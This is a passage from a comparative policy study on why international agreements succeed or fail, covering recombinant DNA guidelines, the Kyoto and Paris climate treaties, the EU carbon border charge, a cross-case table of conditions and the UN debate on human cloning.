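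The usual reply is that scientists had learned the risks were smaller than they had feared. Talbot wrote that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones without any demonstrated hazard. The National Academies also attributed the decline in concern to accumulated experience, although its publication quotes Senator Al Gore on the need to stay ahead of other countries in biotechnology.

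Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because European scientists had worried about falling behind since 1974, yet the NIH made its first guidelines stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The Falmouth meeting gave officials a scientific reason to change course. But the commercial stakes were also rising, because researchers first made human insulin in bacteria in 1978. Some of the most direct tests came after the main revision. In 1979, EMBO's experiment showed that DNA from a mouse virus was less infectious when put into bacteria than on its own. The NIH published its plan for assessing risks that September.

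In 1978, the NIH was relying heavily on the judgement of experts, many of whom wanted to do the experiments. Competition probably explains why countries relaxed their rules so quickly and matched one another so closely. Later evidence supported the relaxation, so they did not have to reverse it.

### The Commission's draft directive

On 5 December 1978, less than three weeks before the NIH issued its relaxed guidelines, the European Commission proposed a directive for the European Community. Anyone planning recombinant DNA work, in a university or a company, would have to notify a national authority, which would have 90 days to respond. All but low-risk work would need approval in advance. The Commission argued that bacteria and viruses can spread across borders, and that industrial laboratories could ignore rules that bound academic ones only as a condition of funding.

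British employers complained that the European Community's draft rules on recombinant DNA were out of date and would handicap the Community against countries outside it. A House of Lords committee called the draft too restrictive for a fast-moving field, and France and Denmark also opposed it. British trade unions welcomed the proposal and wanted similar rules beyond the Community. The European Science Foundation argued that its members already had similar precautions or soon would.

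The Commission withdrew the draft in favour of a recommendation, which does not bind member states. The Council of Ministers adopted the recommendation in June 1982. Its main provision was that laboratories should register their work with national authorities.

A wider treaty on laboratory research had little chance after that. No accident had alarmed neighbouring countries, as Chernobyl later would, and governments had already adopted similar rules on their scientists' advice. These scientists generally preferred their own organisations to intergovernmental ones. Berg had been unwilling to invite the World Health Organization to Asilomar because he thought it too bureaucratic. The scientific unions' committee, which included members from East and West, concluded in 1978 that nobody had identified a risk unique to recombinant DNA. Critics questioned the committee's impartiality, especially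 after it discouraged press coverage of a 1979 conference on risk. But governments had little reason to negotiate limits on a danger their advisers considered small.

### Releases, trade and the Cartagena Protocol

In the 1980s companies wanted to use modified organisms in factories and fields. The OECD published *Recombinant DNA Safety Considerations* in 1986, recommending good industrial practice for low-risk organisms and case-by-case review of releases into the environment. The report found no scientific basis for special legislation on recombinant DNA techniques. Dixon reports in *Genetic Engineers Call for Regulation* that scientists at a meeting two years later asked the British adviser John Beringer to take their concerns about releases to the OECD, but did not formally recommend international regulation.

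The European Community took a stricter approach in April 1990, when it adopted one directive on modified microorganisms in laboratories and factories and another on deliberate releases and products. The directives gave companies binding duties in every member state, more than eleven years after the Commission's first attempt. The United States relied mainly on existing laws for food, pesticides and plants. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) found systematic differences between British, German and American regulation of later biotechnology. The common rules of the 1970s had not led to a lasting common approach to all the products of laboratory research.

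Governments eventually negotiated a treaty on trade in modified organisms, the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. They adopted it in January 2000 under the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and it entered into force in September 2003. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism intended for release into the environment, such as seed, the exporting country or the exporter must notify the importing country and obtain its consent. The importing country may refuse as a precaution even if the science is uncertain. Crops shipped for food, animal feed or processing face a lighter procedure based on shared information, and organisms going to a contained laboratory are exempt from the consent procedure.

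The protocol has more than 170 parties. The United States signed the parent convention but never ratified it, so it cannot join the protocol. Canada, Argentina and Australia, which also export large amounts of modified crops, have not joined either. Their exporters still have to follow the laws of importing countries that have joined.

For laboratory research, the spread of guidelines by imitation seems to have taken the place of a treaty. Fifty years after Asilomar, no treaty sets containment levels for ordinary recombinant DNA work, while the NIH Guidelines remain in force in revised form. Hammond (2020), in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*, says few people outside American science noticed when the NIH replaced the Guidelines' original advisory committee in 2019. Imitation may also have helped delay binding rules for European companies, since the science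 foundation argued against the 1978 directive on the grounds that national rules were already similar. There is less reason to think it delayed the Cartagena Protocol, because importing countries wanted a say over foreign seeds and crops, which laboratory guidelines could not give them.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) suggests that governance like that of genetic engineering might suit AI that is easy to obtain but may pose great risks. The recombinant DNA guidelines are weak evidence for this because the hazard they were meant to control never appeared. The guidelines spread quickly while scientists were worried, but any country could relax its own version without asking the others. A treaty might have slowed the relaxation, probably delaying useful research for little gain in safety. If the danger had been real, the least cautious country could have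 relaxed its rules and put pressure on the rest to do the same.

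## Consent at home and the lack of binding emission limits

Climate change has materialized, unlike the hazard that prompted the recombinant DNA guidelines, and governments have passed far more laws to address it. As with CFCs, a state that cuts its own emissions is still affected by those of other states, yet no treaty sets binding limits on all the large emitters.

Domestic consent is the approval a government needs from legislatures, agencies and organised interests to join an agreement and carry it out. A vote on ratification is the most visible part. But a government that joins a climate treaty also needs laws or regulations to cut emissions, which gives the industries that would pay for the cuts another chance to resist.

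A lack of consent at home can block a treaty without a vote. The government may sign the treaty but never send it to the legislature because it expects to lose the vote, as the United States did with the Kyoto Protocol. Or its negotiating partners may expect the same result and settle for a weaker text, as they did in Paris in 2015.

### What the three treaties require

| Treaty | Binding limits on emissions | Other main duties |
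|---|---|---|
| Framework Convention, 1992 | None | Report emissions and adopt climate programmes |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Industrial countries that ratified, at first for 2008–2012 | Measure and report emissions |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | None | Submit a target every five years, pursue measures to meet it and report progress |

The Framework Convention set a goal of avoiding dangerous interference with the climate but no quantified limits, mainly because the United States resisted them. The Senate approved it unanimously, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). But the Senate's foreign relations committee said at the time that any later agreement with targets and timetables would also need the Senate's approval.

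The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets that required the European Union to cut its emissions to 8 per cent below their 1990 level, the United States 7 per cent and Japan 6 per cent. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. A country above its limit could buy permits from one below it. In 2001 the parties agreed that a country that still missed its target would have to make up the excess, plus another 30 per cent, in the next period. A government could avoid this penalty by refusing a target for the next period or by leaving the protocol, and in 2011 Canada gave notice that it was leaving.

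The Paris Agreement requires each state to submit an emissions target, although news reports, including AP's, often call the pledges voluntary. Each government chooses its own target, and missing it does not in itself break the agreement. A state that promises a 40 per cent cut, takes serious measures, reports honestly and achieves only 25 per cent has met its legal duties. The committee that reviews compliance cannot punish any state, even one that breaches the agreement by submitting no target.

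American law influenced this design down to single words. On the last day of the Paris talks, the American delegation noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide cuts. Its lawyers thought this might create a new obligation that needed Senate approval, so the text was changed to "should".

### From the energy tax to Kyoto, 1993–2001

In February 1993 President Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, measured in British thermal units. Its main purpose was to reduce the budget deficit, but it would also have discouraged burning coal and oil. The House of Representatives passed it in May by 219 votes to 213. Manufacturers, farmers and energy producers fought it, and David Boren, a Democrat from oil-producing Oklahoma, had a deciding vote on the Senate's finance committee. The Senate dropped the tax, and Congress settled for raising the motor fuel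 tax by 4.3 cents a gallon.

The administration's climate plan that October relied mostly on voluntary measures. The United States therefore had no national limit on emissions when it entered the negotiations on a protocol. In Berlin in 1995, it agreed with the other parties that the protocol would set limits for industrial countries and add no new commitments for developing ones.

The Senate objected to that bargain on 25 July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997) records 95 votes for the Byrd-Hagel resolution and none against, with five senators not voting. In the resolution, the Senate advised against signing any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would set new limits for industrial countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" for developing countries within the same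 period. The resolution was non-binding and had 65 sponsors, according to an article printed in the Congressional Record (1997). The first sponsor was Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia.

In Putnam's terms, the Senate used the resolution to announce that the deal US diplomats had accepted in Berlin was outside the set the United States could ratify. Sunstein points out that even the Montreal Protocol would have failed the resolution's test, because it gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. The Senate had approved that treaty unanimously, after voting 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan for strong controls.

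Other governments could not have missed the warning. *Global Climate Change* (Byrd 1998) reports that the Senate's monitoring group, which included John Kerry and Chuck Hagel, was part of the American delegation at Kyoto. The delegation asked developing countries to accept limits at some future date. They refused, but the delegation still agreed to the 7 per cent cut. Richard Benedick, who had led the American team on ozone, later wrote that people on both sides of the Atlantic already knew the United States could never join.

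The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but promised not to seek ratification without "meaningful participation" by developing countries. Congress barred the EPA from spending money on rules to carry it out, so the agency could not regulate while diplomats negotiated, an approach that had worked for ozone. In 2001 President Bush rejected the protocol, citing its cost and the exemption for China and India.

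### What Americans expected to pay and gain

Sunstein attributes the different outcomes on ozone and climate largely to what American officials thought each treaty would cost and achieve. He uses EPA figures for Montreal and a 2000 study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

| Billions of dollars, for the United States only | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
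| Montreal limits, United States alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto Protocol, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto limits, United States alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

Most of the benefits of protecting the ozone layer came from preventing skin cancer. Without controls, the EPA projected, the disease would kill more than five million Americans by 2165. If the United States had acted alone, the benefits would still have been about 65 times the costs. Ozone loss by 2050 would have been 10.4 per cent instead of 15.7 per cent, but by 2100 it would have been 49 per cent instead of 50 per cent because other countries' emissions would have grown. The United States could therefore justify acting first and still gain a great deal from a treaty.

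Kyoto offered much less because it covered so little of the problem. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that it would reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. They put its cost to the United States at $91 billion if every country could trade emission permits, $325 billion if only industrial countries could, and $852 billion if none could. Sunstein gives a net worldwide loss of $242 billion, or about half that if the money Eastern European countries would have earned from selling permits counts as a benefit.

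These figures are less precise than they look in the table. The ozone estimates are in 1985 dollars and the climate estimates in 1990 dollars. The ozone study also gave great weight to harm in the distant future, and Sunstein acknowledges that doing the same for climate change could raise the benefits dramatically. The zero in the last row is his own assumption. The $325 billion beside it is probably too low, because it includes savings from foreign permits that American companies could not have bought if no other country had joined. Correcting this would make acting alone look even worse.

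Officials also disagreed about the cost. In an early study, the Clinton administration estimated that the average family's energy bill would rise by $70 to $110 a year by 2010. The Department of Energy expected electricity prices to rise by 20 to 86 per cent. A widely publicized study funded by industry predicted a loss of $2,700 per household, which Sunstein considers wildly inflated.

Guzman (2009), in *Climate Change and U.S. Interests*, concludes instead that the United States would be better off paying the full cost of mitigation itself than letting emissions continue unchecked. Sunstein, however, evaluates only the Kyoto treaty, which would barely have slowed warming, whereas Guzman compares the cost of mitigation with the cost of doing nothing. A country could therefore reasonably reject Kyoto and still want a much stronger agreement.

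Sunstein thinks senators had a general sense that Kyoto would cost a lot and do little. He does not claim that they studied such figures, and they could not have seen the Nordhaus and Boyer study when they voted in 1997. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes his analysis as sobering but argues that national totals are a poor guide to what American politicians will do. The defeat of Clinton's energy tax supports that objection, since the tax failed because of who would pay, and the fight did not depend on an estimate of the harm from climate change.

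### Cap and trade, executive rules and withdrawal, 2003–2026

Congress considered domestic emission limits several times. In 2003 the Senate voted 55 to 43 against capping emissions at their 2000 level. Two years later it voted 53 to 44 for a resolution that favoured mandatory limits in principle, provided they did not significantly harm the economy.

In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act covers greenhouse gases. The same law had helped push American CFC producers towards a treaty, and it was part of the reason DuPont, General Electric and several power companies joined environmental groups in asking Congress for a national cap on emissions. The companies preferred a market in permits to EPA regulation.

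The House passed a cap-and-trade bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Under cap and trade, the government issues a fixed number of permits, and each company must hand one in for every tonne it emits. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply sell their spare permits to those that can't. The bill would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020. It would also have made importers of some goods buy permits if the exporting country had no comparable policy.

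President Obama took the 17 per cent figure to the Copenhagen climate conference that December and made it conditional on the legislation. He could not offer more than the bill contained, and the Senate had not passed it. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa negotiated a short political accord in which countries would list their own targets. Several states objected, so the conference only "took note" of the accord.

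The bill died in July 2010, when the Senate's Democratic leaders gave up looking for the 60 votes needed to end debate. That was seven months after Copenhagen, so the bill's failure can't explain the outcome there, though doubt about its chances might. China also opposed binding limits for itself, so a US law alone would not have produced a treaty. In *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Lieberman argued that the 1997 conditions still applied.

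The threat of regulation did not unite industry as it had on ozone, because coal companies had no substitute product to sell, while DuPont could hope to sell substitutes for CFCs. Opponents also had a fair chance of removing the threat. In June 2010, 47 senators voted to cancel the EPA's finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, four short of a majority.

Obama then relied on executive power. In August 2015, four months before the Paris conference, the EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut power stations' carbon dioxide emissions to 32 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. The plan helped Obama show other governments that he had a policy, but it never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in February 2016 and ruled in 2022 that the EPA had lacked the authority for its main method. Power stations' emissions had fallen by more than 32 per cent by 2019 anyway,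 largely because gas had replaced coal.

Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a Senate vote, relying on the Senate's approval of the 1992 convention. A later president could leave just as easily. Donald Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal on his first day back in office. The United Nations' notice to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025), gave 27 January 2026 as the date the second withdrawal would take effect.

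In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to leave the Framework Convention itself. Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg (2026), in *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty*, say it is legally unclear whether he can do this without Congress, because the Senate approved the convention. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives 27 February 2027 as the departure date. A future president would have to bring the country back into the convention before rejoining the Paris Agreement. The Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group that opposes the withdrawal, thinks a president could reverse it, but expects a new two-thirds Senate vote to be nearly impossible to win.

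### Europe's trading system

Europe also failed to pass an energy tax. In 1992 the European Commission proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that the Community's main competitors adopted something similar, which they did not. Britain also objected to European taxes in principle, and tax measures needed the agreement of every member state.

The EU then turned to emissions trading, which the United States had demanded at Kyoto and Europeans had distrusted. Environmental laws needed only a qualified majority of member states, so no single government could veto the system. The EU adopted it in 2003 and started it in January 2005, covering power stations and heavy industry. Changing the legal form made domestic consent easier to get. But the EU built this system after the Kyoto treaty, largely to meet its limit under that treaty.

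In the first years governments issued too many permits, and the price fell almost to zero in 2007. The EU later tightened the cap. By 2024 the power stations and factories in the system emitted about half as much as in 2005, although subsidised wind and solar power account for part of the fall.

Sunstein, whose figures ended in 2003, expected widespread failure to comply with the Kyoto Protocol. Of the 15 countries then sharing the EU's target, only France, Sweden and Britain were within their limits. But every country that stayed in the protocol for the whole first period complied, though nine needed permits or credits from elsewhere. The collapse of Soviet-era industry and the 2008 recession made this much easier. Russia's limit was its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen to about 70 per cent of that before the Kyoto conference began. The record fits the warning from Downs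 and colleagues that good compliance can reflect undemanding promises.

Before Copenhagen, the EU pledged to cut its emissions by 20 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020 whatever other countries did, and offered to cut them by 30 per cent if other developed countries made comparable commitments and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU judged that they had not done enough and stayed at 20 per cent. Neither the United States nor China valued the extra ten points enough to accept binding limits in return, and both knew the EU would make the 20 per cent cut regardless. European leaders were not in the room when the final accord took shape.

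The EU had more success in 2011, when it agreed to a second Kyoto period in exchange for talks on an agreement that would apply to all countries, which led to the Paris Agreement. But Japan and Russia refused new Kyoto limits, and the second period bound mainly European countries and Australia. In Paris the EU wanted binding targets for all the large emitters, but it got universal participation without binding targets.

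The EU's emissions trading system gave free permits to industries that faced foreign competition, such as steel and cement. This kept factories from moving abroad, but it also gave firms less reason to seek a treaty. They might have pressed harder for limits in other countries if the system had put them at a greater disadvantage.

### The conference in Antalya

The parties to the climate treaties meet every year and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. Their latest conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Türkiye, on 22 November 2026, two days late. The hosts had proposed two general decisions, together called the Antalya Pact, and neither passed, according to the Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026).

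The EU, Panama and the Marshall Islands were among those that rejected the COP31 text because it did not mention fossil fuels. Bloomberg's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) reports that Russia had ruled out any mention of them, and that Saudi Arabia had pressed for the passages on carbon capture. India and others resisted a new global target for electricity use. The United States sent no official delegation for the second year running (CBS News, *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*), so American opposition can't directly explain the lack of agreement.

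COP31 was the first climate summit since Copenhagen to end without a headline deal, according to The National's *Climate talks collapse without deal at Cop31 in Turkey* (2026). But the deal would have been a political statement that bound no country to an emission limit. The parties still adopted 46 narrower decisions on matters such as finance and carbon markets, according to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*. The reporting duties and national targets under the Paris Agreement also continue.

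The rejected draft estimated that fully implementing current national plans would lead to just over 2.5 °C of warming, compared with more than 4 °C expected before the Paris Agreement. The agreement probably deserves credit for only part of the difference, because solar panels, wind turbines and batteries became far cheaper over the same years, helped by national subsidies in Germany, China and elsewhere.

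### Free-riding, conflict at home and the growth of national laws

The oldest explanation for the lack of binding limits is free-riding, or leaving the cuts to others. Barrett argues that a treaty can overcome this only if it makes joining and complying worthwhile for each state, as the trade restrictions did for ozone. Kyoto had nothing similar. The political scientist David Victor agrees that the incentives are poor but puts more blame on the design of the talks. In *The Collapse of the Kyoto Protocol* (2001) and *Global Warming Gridlock* (2011), he argues that governments can reliably promise policies but not emission levels, which depend on economic growth and fuel prices. He proposes that a small group of large emitters begin by exchanging such promises.

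Much of the record fits this view. The Senate's resolution was about what other countries would do, and Europe's first carbon tax depended on what its competitors did. Canada left Kyoto when complying would have meant buying many permits. But free-riding doesn't explain why so many states acted anyway. Europe, Japan and others ratified Kyoto after the United States had rejected it, and no other country left the Paris Agreement when Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017.

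In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger found little evidence that governments based their climate policies on whether other countries were free-riding. They argue that the main conflict is inside each country, between groups that would gain from climate policy and groups that depend on fossil fuels, and that policy changes when one side gains power over the other.

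Such a conflict can block a treaty that would benefit the country. Suppose 60 senators each represent constituents who would together gain 4 units from a treaty, and the other 40 each represent constituents who would together lose 3. The country would gain 240 and lose 120, a net gain of 120. If senators vote for their own constituents' interests, the treaty gets 60 votes and fails, because it needs 67.

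The energy tax, the 2003 vote and the bill of 2009–2010 all fit a conflict between domestic winners and losers. Coal, oil and manufacturing states supplied much of the opposition, including from Democrats. The Byrd-Hagel vote is harder to explain this way. If that conflict had been the only one, some senators from states without coal or oil should have voted against the resolution. Its wording did make it easy to support, since senators who wanted a treaty could treat it as a list of conditions. Still, a demand that China and India share the burden won 95 votes, while a domestic cap six years later won 43. Senators disagreed about whether to pay for cuts at home, but they shared an objection to paying while competitors did not.

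Amanda Kennard and Keith Schnakenberg argued in a 2023 comment on Aklin and Mildenberger's article that, in the simplest model of free-riding, a state makes only the cuts that benefit it on balance, whatever other states do. It would not change its policy when another state withdrew, so a lack of reaction does not refute the model. Free-riding and domestic opposition are also compatible explanations. Foreign free-riding gives domestic opponents a good argument against cuts, and powerful domestic opponents make a government more likely to free-ride.

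Terry Townshend and co-authors were more hopeful in *How national legislation can help to solve climate change* (2013). Of the 33 countries they studied, 32 had passed important climate or energy laws or were working on them. They argued that such laws make a treaty easier to reach, because they create the institutions for measuring and cutting emissions and show politicians that action can have benefits at home. Britain had set a legal limit on its 2050 emissions in its Climate Change Act of 2008, and Mexico passed a general climate law in 2012. Researchers at the London School of Economics counted about 60 climate laws and policies worldwide in 1997 and more than 1,200 by 2017.

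The count is a poor measure of how strict the laws are, and it includes executive policies as well as acts of parliament. There is some evidence that the laws have an effect. In a 2020 statistical study, Shaikh Eskander and Sam Fankhauser estimated that each new law reduced a country's carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output by 0.78 per cent a year over its first three years, and by 1.79 per cent a year after that.

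Events up to 2015 partly supported Townshend and his co-authors. The United States and China announced national targets together in November 2014, and more than 180 countries submitted plans before or during the Paris conference. Officials could hardly have prepared credible plans without some policy at home. But the Paris Agreement mostly recorded what each government had already decided to promise, and twelve years of further laws have not led the large emitters to accept limits set by anyone else. Treaties also lead to laws, as with the European emissions trading system. A new government can also repeal a law, as Australia's did with its carbon price in 2014.

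National laws therefore seem to have made a treaty on procedures possible without making states willing to accept binding emission limits. A government that already has a climate law can submit a plan with little extra work, but giving up the right to weaken that plan later is harder, particularly in a country where the next election may bring opponents of the law to power.

### The carbon border charge

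The EU has recently added market access pressure to its climate policy, an approach it had tried once before. From 2012 it required airlines to hold emission permits for flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. China told its airlines not to take part, and Congress passed a law allowing the US government to forbid American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the rule for long-distance flights within a year. In 2016 ICAO, the UN aviation agency, adopted a scheme under which airlines offset growth in their emissions above a baseline. The European rule probably helped bring about that agreement, but the offsetting scheme is much weaker than a cap.

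The EU's carbon border charge, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. From October 2023, importers had to report the emissions from making these goods, and they became liable to pay for goods imported from January 2026. The charge will rise until 2034 as the EU withdraws free permits from its own producers.

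Suppose making a tonne of foreign steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, the European permit price is €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and free permits have been phased out. The importer owes €160 for each tonne of steel. If the steelmaker has paid a carbon price of €30 per tonne of carbon dioxide at home, the importer owes only €100, and the exporting country's government keeps the other €60. A foreign government can therefore collect the money itself by putting a price on carbon.

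That reward applies only to what the country sells to Europe, while a general carbon price would apply to everything its steelmakers produce. A country that exports a tenth of its steel to the EU has much less reason to change its law than one that exports half. Its producers can also send their cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, as shipowners could with double-hulled tankers.

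Some countries have moved toward the carbon pricing the EU wanted. Türkiye, which sends about two-fifths of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in July 2025 that provides for emissions trading. China extended its trading system to steel, cement and aluminium the same year. Both already had long-term climate targets, so the EU's carbon border charge may have affected when they acted more than whether they did.

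Russia complained to the World Trade Organization about the charge in 2025, and India and China have criticised it as unfair to developing countries. At COP30 in November 2025 the parties set up a three-year dialogue on trade (C2ES, 2026), which covers carbon border adjustments, according to SDG News (2025). In Antalya, sources in the Turkish presidency claimed that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels but that the EU then objected to provisions on trade (Hürriyet Daily News, *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*). The EU's explanation of the deadlock focused on fossil fuels, and the presidency had an interest in spreading the blame.

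The United States has used its own market against carbon pricing. Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026) mentions that the Trump administration warned of tariffs on countries that support a carbon tax on shipping. In October 2025, after American threats, members of the International Maritime Organization postponed a vote on such a charge for a year. One large market pushed other governments towards a stricter rule on tankers, but two of the largest are pushing in opposite directions on carbon.

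## The conditions compared across the cases

In 1987 the ozone negotiators had a framework convention and figures on CFC production, and they agreed on binding limits for the main producers. By 2015 the climate negotiators had a framework convention, good data on emissions and many draft texts, but they did not agree on comparable limits. Something the two cases do not share must explain the different results.

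The eight conditions below refer to the time of the main negotiations, and each is either true or false of a case.

- Regulated producers: firms with a large share of world output faced national rules, or expected them soon, and wanted the same limits on their rivals.
- Large market: a state that had the rule made foreign firms meet it before they could sell or operate there, or credibly threatened to.
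- Few suppliers: ten or fewer states, counting the European Community as one, made nearly all of the technology.
- Affordable compliance: most firms could meet the limit with existing equipment, or with a substitute they expected soon, and stay in business.
- Visible harm: people in one state could see or measure damage that came from another.
- Draft text: negotiators began with a document that contained most of the substance of the final agreement.
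- Checkable compliance: other governments could discover a serious breach without relying on the violator's own account.
- Consent: the leading states obtained all the approvals they needed at home.

An agreement counts as a success here if it sets specific common limits on most of the activity that governments wanted to control. The ozone, tanker and missile agreements meet this standard. The agreements on personal data and nuclear safety mostly set general principles and duties instead. In the table, a question mark means the answer is debatable.

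| Condition | Ozone | Tankers | Missiles | Personal data | Nuclear safety | Recombinant DNA | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated producers | Yes | No? | No? | No | No | No | No |
| Large market | No? | Yes | No | No | No | No | No? |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes? | No | No |
| Affordable compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes | No? |
| Visible harm | Yes? | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes? |
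| Draft text | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Checkable compliance | Yes | Yes | No? | No | No? | No | Yes |
| Consent | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Untested | No |
| Result | Specific limits | Specific limits | Specific limits | General principles | General duties | No treaty | No binding limits on all large emitters |

### The doubtful cells

Only the American CFC makers clearly wanted their rivals bound by the same rules. Some tanker owners may have wanted a common rule too, but there is little evidence that they lobbied for one. On missiles, the US government worried about foreign competitors, but evidence of its exporters' views is hard to find. If a government acting for its firms is enough to meet this condition, the missile entry becomes a yes.

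The trade bills before Congress in 1987 put some market pressure on foreign CFC producers. The cell is marked "no" because the most important trade restrictions were part of the Montreal Protocol itself and did not exist before it. On climate, the EU has applied market pressure in only a few sectors, and its carbon border charge came after the Paris Agreement.

A few countries sold nuclear reactors, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety covers the operation of nuclear plants, which more than thirty countries had. The small number of sellers therefore did little to bring about the treaty. The convention was affordable partly because its wording made allowances for old Soviet-designed plants. Cost is hard to judge in any of the cases, because negotiators choose limits that their own countries can afford.

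Whether harm was visible depends on how strictly one reads the condition. When countries signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had measured the ozone hole but not proved its cause. They can measure global warming too, but nobody can trace a particular flood to one country's emissions. Both cases meet the condition on a loose reading and neither does on a strict one, so visible harm can't explain why the results differed.

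The draft-text cell for ozone says no because the Vienna Convention set no limits on any chemical.

On missiles, intelligence agencies caught some forbidden sales and missed others. Being able to check compliance is also of little use if nobody is willing to complain. In nuclear safety, the other parties did not call Japan's lack of an independent regulator a breach, even though it was public knowledge.

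The United States never accepted the 1992 tanker amendments, but a leading state's consent seems to matter less when its own law is already stricter.

### Two paired comparisons

Ozone loss and climate change both affect the whole atmosphere, but the two cases differ on four conditions besides the draft text: regulated producers, few suppliers, affordable compliance and consent. These conditions tend to occur together. A cheap substitute makes it easier to divide an industry, and a divided industry makes it easier to win votes in a legislature, so comparing these two cases cannot show which condition mattered most.

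Clean energy has become far cheaper since Kyoto, but the large emitters still have not accepted binding limits. A cheap substitute may therefore help only if the regulated firms expect to sell it themselves, as DuPont did, though this evidence is limited.

The missile and recombinant DNA cases both began with American rules that other countries copied closely. In both, compliance was affordable, and nobody abroad had suffered visible harm. But seven governments could withhold much of the most advanced missile technology, whereas laboratories in some thirty countries could soon splice genes. This suggests that having few suppliers matters more than having well-written rules.

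The missile and recombinant DNA cases also differ in how long the perceived danger lasted, which the list leaves out. Governments went on believing that missiles were dangerous, while scientists decided within about three years that most recombinant DNA work was not. A treaty on laboratories might therefore have failed even if only seven countries had been able to do the research.

Across the seven cases, a draft text, visible harm and checkable compliance each appear in both successes and failures. Affordable compliance appears in every success and also in one failure, recombinant DNA, so it may be necessary but isn't enough. Consent is almost part of the result, since a government that has joined an agreement has usually obtained consent. It helps predict the result only when there is evidence about it beforehand, such as the Senate's vote before Kyoto.

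The clearest difference between the successes and the other cases is that each success had some way of dealing with foreign competitors. In the ozone case, the main American producers wanted their foreign competitors to be bound by rules too. The United States could keep foreign tankers out of its ports, and in the missile case there were few enough competitors to negotiate with. The data, recombinant DNA and climate cases met none of these three conditions. Nuclear safety met only the third, since there were few reactor sellers.

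### Human cloning

Human cloning is a useful test because governments largely agreed on what to forbid. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many countries banned reproductive cloning, the making of a cloned embryo to produce a baby. *Variations and voids* (Pattinson and Caulfield, 2004) surveyed thirty countries and found none whose laws or guidelines permitted it. Seven of the thirty, including the United States, had no national legislation on cloning.

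The thirty countries disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists take stem cells from a cloned embryo and never implant it. Seventeen did not permit it, and up to thirteen might have. Britain and Belgium allowed it by law, and China allowed it by ministerial regulation.

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning alone, with talks on research cloning to follow. Both countries had banned research cloning at home but did not expect the rest of the world to agree to a ban. According to *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005*, a history by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, about 40 states wanted a ban on both kinds of cloning by autumn 2002. The United States lobbied against the narrower treaty. Early in 2003 the German parliament told the country's diplomats to change their position, so Germany no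 longer had domestic support for the proposal it had co-sponsored.

That November a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter until 2005. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration calls on states to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it is incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life.

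The shared ban on reproductive cloning was not enough to produce a treaty because each side preferred no treaty to the one the other side wanted. Langlois (2017), in *The global governance of human cloning*, explains that some states thought a ban on reproductive cloning alone would implicitly endorse research cloning. States that wanted to allow the research could not accept a complete ban. In an invented example, a treaty against reproductive cloning is worth 1 to every state. If it leaves out research cloning, opponents of the research lose 3 because the treaty seems to approve the practice. If it bans research cloning too, the states that want to allow it lose 3. Either treaty leaves one side worse off by 2 than having no treaty.

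National bans also made the treaty less valuable. A government that had already outlawed reproductive cloning would gain only from stopping it elsewhere, and no country was permitting it. The opponents of research cloning could not easily wait for a second treaty. They argued that scientists were hurrying to begin the research before the UN acted, so a delay would favour the other side. By contrast, countries that wanted a treaty on nuclear waste accepted a promise of later talks, perhaps because agreeing to a treaty on power plants did not seem to mean approving anything they opposed.

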